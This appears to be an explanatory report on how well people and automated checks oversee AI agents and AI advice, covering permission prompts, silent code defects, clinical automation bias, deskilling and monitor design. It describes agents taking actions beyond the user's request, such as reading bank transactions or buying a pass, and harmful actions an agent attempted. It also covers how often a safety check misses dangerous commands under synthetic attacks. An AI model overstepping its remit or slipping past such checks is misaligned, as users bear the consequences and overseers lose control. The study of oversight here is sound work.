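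Anthropic had the same commercial interest in this result as in its comparison of flagged sessions. It also didn't report how often the check blocked harmless commands in these sessions. This makes the 89% hard to interpret, because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. But Anthropic reported that in an earlier test the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, so indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain the score. The gap between the testers and the check is too large to dismiss because of the company's interest. The 13.6% is less reliable as an estimate of how well programmers review commands in their own work.

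An invented case shows what such a rate would mean over a year. Suppose that a programmer sees 100 prompts a day for 250 days and that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. The programmer then sees 25,000 prompts, of which 25 are dangerous:

| Reviewer | Share caught | Dangerous commands caught | Dangerous commands that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 4 | 21 |
| Testers on average | 13.6% | 3 | 22 |
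| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 1 | 24 |
| Automated check | 89% | 22 | 3 |

The programmer would go about ten working days between dangerous commands, while Anthropic's testers encountered theirs within a single session. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If the same is true of checking commands, the table may overstate how well people catch dangerous ones.

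### Silent defects in an agent's code

Programmers have more time to check finished code than to answer a permission prompt. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills an agent and six short programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a defect that made the supplied tests fail in another two. In the remaining two, the defect was silent, meaning the code passed every test but broke a stated requirement or failed on an unusual input. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

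Participants still missed 43 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 61%. A scarcity of defects can't explain this miss rate, because four of every six tasks contained a defect of some kind. In 34 of those 43 cases, participants rated their confidence in the faulty solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Asking participants how carefully they had checked was more informative than asking how sure they were. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 on average when they caught a silent defect and 3.49 when they missed one. The rating was useful mainly for comparing reviews by the same person, since some people give high ratings however carefully they check. A manager may therefore learn more about whether a review was sound by asking "Did you check this more carefully than usual?" than by asking "Are you sure?"

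Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time probably went into fixing it. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), presumably reading or thinking. An employer who used keyboard activity as a sign of attention would tend to rank reviewers in the wrong order. Heart rate and breathing didn't distinguish good reviews from bad ones, and eye movements weren't a reliable guide either.

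Programming skill mattered more than familiarity with agents. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI did no better than those who rarely did.

The order of the tasks allowed a small test of the prediction about reliability. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. One success may have been enough to undo the caution produced by a failure. But the lower figure comes from only six people, and a simpler comparison showed no effect. Participants caught 39% of silent defects before they had seen a visible failure and 40% afterwards.

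### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors also miss many planted errors. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, which *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught between a quarter and a third of the factual errors and about the same share of the omissions.

In diagnosis, the person usually forms a judgment alongside the AI, so researchers measure how much wrong advice worsens that judgment. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of this effect. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions to which the researchers had added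 clinically significant errors. The second group scored significantly lower.

Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not that it is worse than no advice. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals included an unaided baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that wrong advice in that study pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline, while correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, since a probability can only grow tenfold if it starts at 10% or less.

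In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) found both kinds of automation bias in experiments with people who read medical images. Their accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion (a risk of commission errors) and when it missed a cancer (a risk of omission errors). Sánchez treats these results as signals rather than established effects because they come from single studies or simulated readings.

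Expertise seems to protect doctors as it did programmers. In a simulation of breast imaging decisions, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that the odds of automation bias were about 91% lower at the higher of two levels of training. The participants were 20 residents who read case descriptions instead of images, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

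These experiments also give people wrong advice far more often than a good system would, so they measure what happens when the AI is wrong, but not whether doctors are better off with it overall.

### When the combination does worse than the AI

Researchers compare people working alone, the AI working alone and the two together. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. They scored 76% with it and 74% with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

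*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations fell short in tasks that involved making a decision and did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something. They also outperformed the better of the two when people alone were better than the AI alone, and fell short when the AI was better.

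A simple model explains the last result. Suppose that an AI is right with probability a, and that a reviewer reverses a share u of its right answers and a share v of its wrong ones. If reversing a wrong answer always produces the right one, then

accuracy of the pair = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)v

This exceeds a, the accuracy of the AI alone, only when

v/u > a/(1 − a)

| Accuracy of the AI | How many times as likely the reviewer must be to reverse a wrong answer as a right one |
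|---|---|
| 60% | More than 1.5 |
| 92% | More than 11.5 |
| 99% | More than 99 |

The more accurate an AI is, the better its reviewer must be at telling right answers from wrong ones to improve the results. A reviewer who reverses 50% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones raises overall accuracy if the AI is right 60% of the time, but lowers it if the AI is right 92% of the time. A less discerning reviewer can still help when missing a wrong answer does much more harm than reversing a right one, as with dangerous commands.

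The meta-analysis covers experiments from before AI agents were in wide use, and some combinations of people and AI do better than its average. One example is Swedish breast screening, where a trial randomly assigned 105,934 participants to readings with or without AI support. According to Sánchez, doctors with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 people screened, compared with 5.0 in standard double reading, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI. The trial compared doctors using AI with doctors alone, so it doesn't show that the combination would beat AI alone.

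### Skill after working with AI

The evidence that people lose skill through using AI is mixed. In a Polish study of colonoscopy, which Sánchez reviews, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before their clinics adopted AI detection. After they had used AI routinely, the rate in unassisted examinations was 22.4%. The study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods, so the fall does not prove that AI caused a loss of skill.

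A Norwegian study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
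| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors found more while they had AI. With adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced.

The Norwegian and Polish studies conflict less than they appear to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, which is compatible with a moderate loss as well as with none. The Polish fall corresponds to an unadjusted ratio of about 0.73, just below that interval. The Norwegian study was also not randomized, since every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. A doctor performing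 a colonoscopy with AI still steers the instrument and watches the screen, so some of the skill stays in use. A programmer who hands a whole task to an agent may get less practice.

Programmers who use AI can also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz soon afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the group without AI averaged 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than the colonoscopy studies, but the experiment measured learning in a single session, not the loss of an existing skill.

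The gap was largest for questions about debugging. This is relevant to the prediction about taking over, because a programmer has to debug when an agent's code fails and the agent can't fix it. Some participants with AI still learned a good deal, particularly those who asked it to explain concepts. But they chose to work that way, so they may have been more motivated from the start.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

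Explanations are a popular remedy, on the theory that a reviewer who sees the AI's reasoning can spot its flaws. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians gave a diagnosis alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with its reasoning as well. When the answer was biased, their diagnoses often failed to improve or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The confidence intervals are very wide (one runs from about 6 to almost 5,900), so the study can't rule out some benefit. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice.

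Warnings that point to the doubtful cases have done better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light produced by three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

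The physicians received all the cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light is probably more important than the general accuracy figure, because physicians can't tell from that figure which recommendation to distrust. The traffic light is useful only if the other models don't share ChatGPT's mistakes.

Friction makes people think before they accept an answer, for example by asking them to make their own decision first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested such designs with 199 people. The designs reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than simple explanations did, but people rated the most effective designs lowest. A company that chooses its review screen by customer satisfaction could easily reject the one that works best.

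The evidence on training is weaker than it looks. Physicians who took the 20-hour course were still misled by ChatGPT's errors, but all 44 had taken it, so nobody knows whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Feedback on their own mistakes may help people more than a general course. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. But participants had also had more practice by then, and every group got feedback, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the feedback.

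*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people supervise an AI agent better if they set rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. For a second group, an automated review allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant. A third group wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

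| | Approve every action | Automated review first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Excessive actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people with their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The comparison is imperfect because Yan assigned people to groups at random at first but later recruited only for the group with rules. Some approvals were also reasonable. For example, most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested action that few would mind.

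### Automating the check

An automated check that catches 89% of dangerous commands could make the human check unnecessary, depending on what happens to the actions it blocks and who notices the dangerous ones it misses.

If the check blocks 89% of the programmer's 25 dangerous commands a year and 0.4% of the harmless ones, it blocks about 22 dangerous commands and 100 harmless ones a year. If it sends all of these to the programmer for a final decision, the programmer sees about one prompt every two days instead of 100 a day, and 18% of them are dangerous instead of 0.1%. Going by the older research, both changes should make the review more careful.

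Yan's experiment is a reason not to count on it. Automated review cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 and raised the share that concerned excessive actions from 39% to 70%, yet people approved slightly more of those actions than the group that saw every prompt. If the programmer also approved 46% of the 22 dangerous commands, ten would go ahead, along with the three that the check missed. That makes 13, compared with 22 under human review alone and three if nobody could overrule the check. However, Yan's sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which is too short to show the benefit of sparing people months of pointless prompts.

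Taking away the power to overrule the check would leave about 100 harmless actions a year with no appeal. Designers also have to choose how many actions the check sends to a person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a check that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates 500, and argues that the second is not necessarily safer, since every escalation draws on the same limited attention. There may be no agreed standard for this choice. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, their agreement was only 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

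The check's misses are harder to deal with, because nothing on the screen marks them. In Anthropic's earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 harmful actions its agent had actually attempted, compared with 11% of the planted commands in the August experiment. Having a person review everything the check allows would help only if the person caught what the check missed. The testers in the August experiment rarely did, and adding their judgment to the check's would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

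A human reviewer may add more in other work. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested AI models as reviewers of clinical notes that other AI systems had written. The models were much worse at noticing that something was missing than at checking what was there. Five kinds of remedy, including different instructions and taking several votes, changed how readily the models objected but not how well they could tell a good note from a bad one. By contrast, the physicians in Biro's experiment missed omissions no more often than other errors. They worked on a different task, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests giving people the checks that a machine does badly.

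Automating the check therefore creates a new supervisory task, which is to find out whether the check still works. Bainbridge raised the same question about alarms. In one respect this is easier than testing a person, because an organisation can run thousands of known dangerous commands through software without causing fatigue or damaging trust. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, did this for Anthropic with synthetic attacks, and the share that the check missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The people who write such tests can take days over them, but they have to imagine what a dangerous command might look like, and they may not have seen many if the check has been handling them for years.
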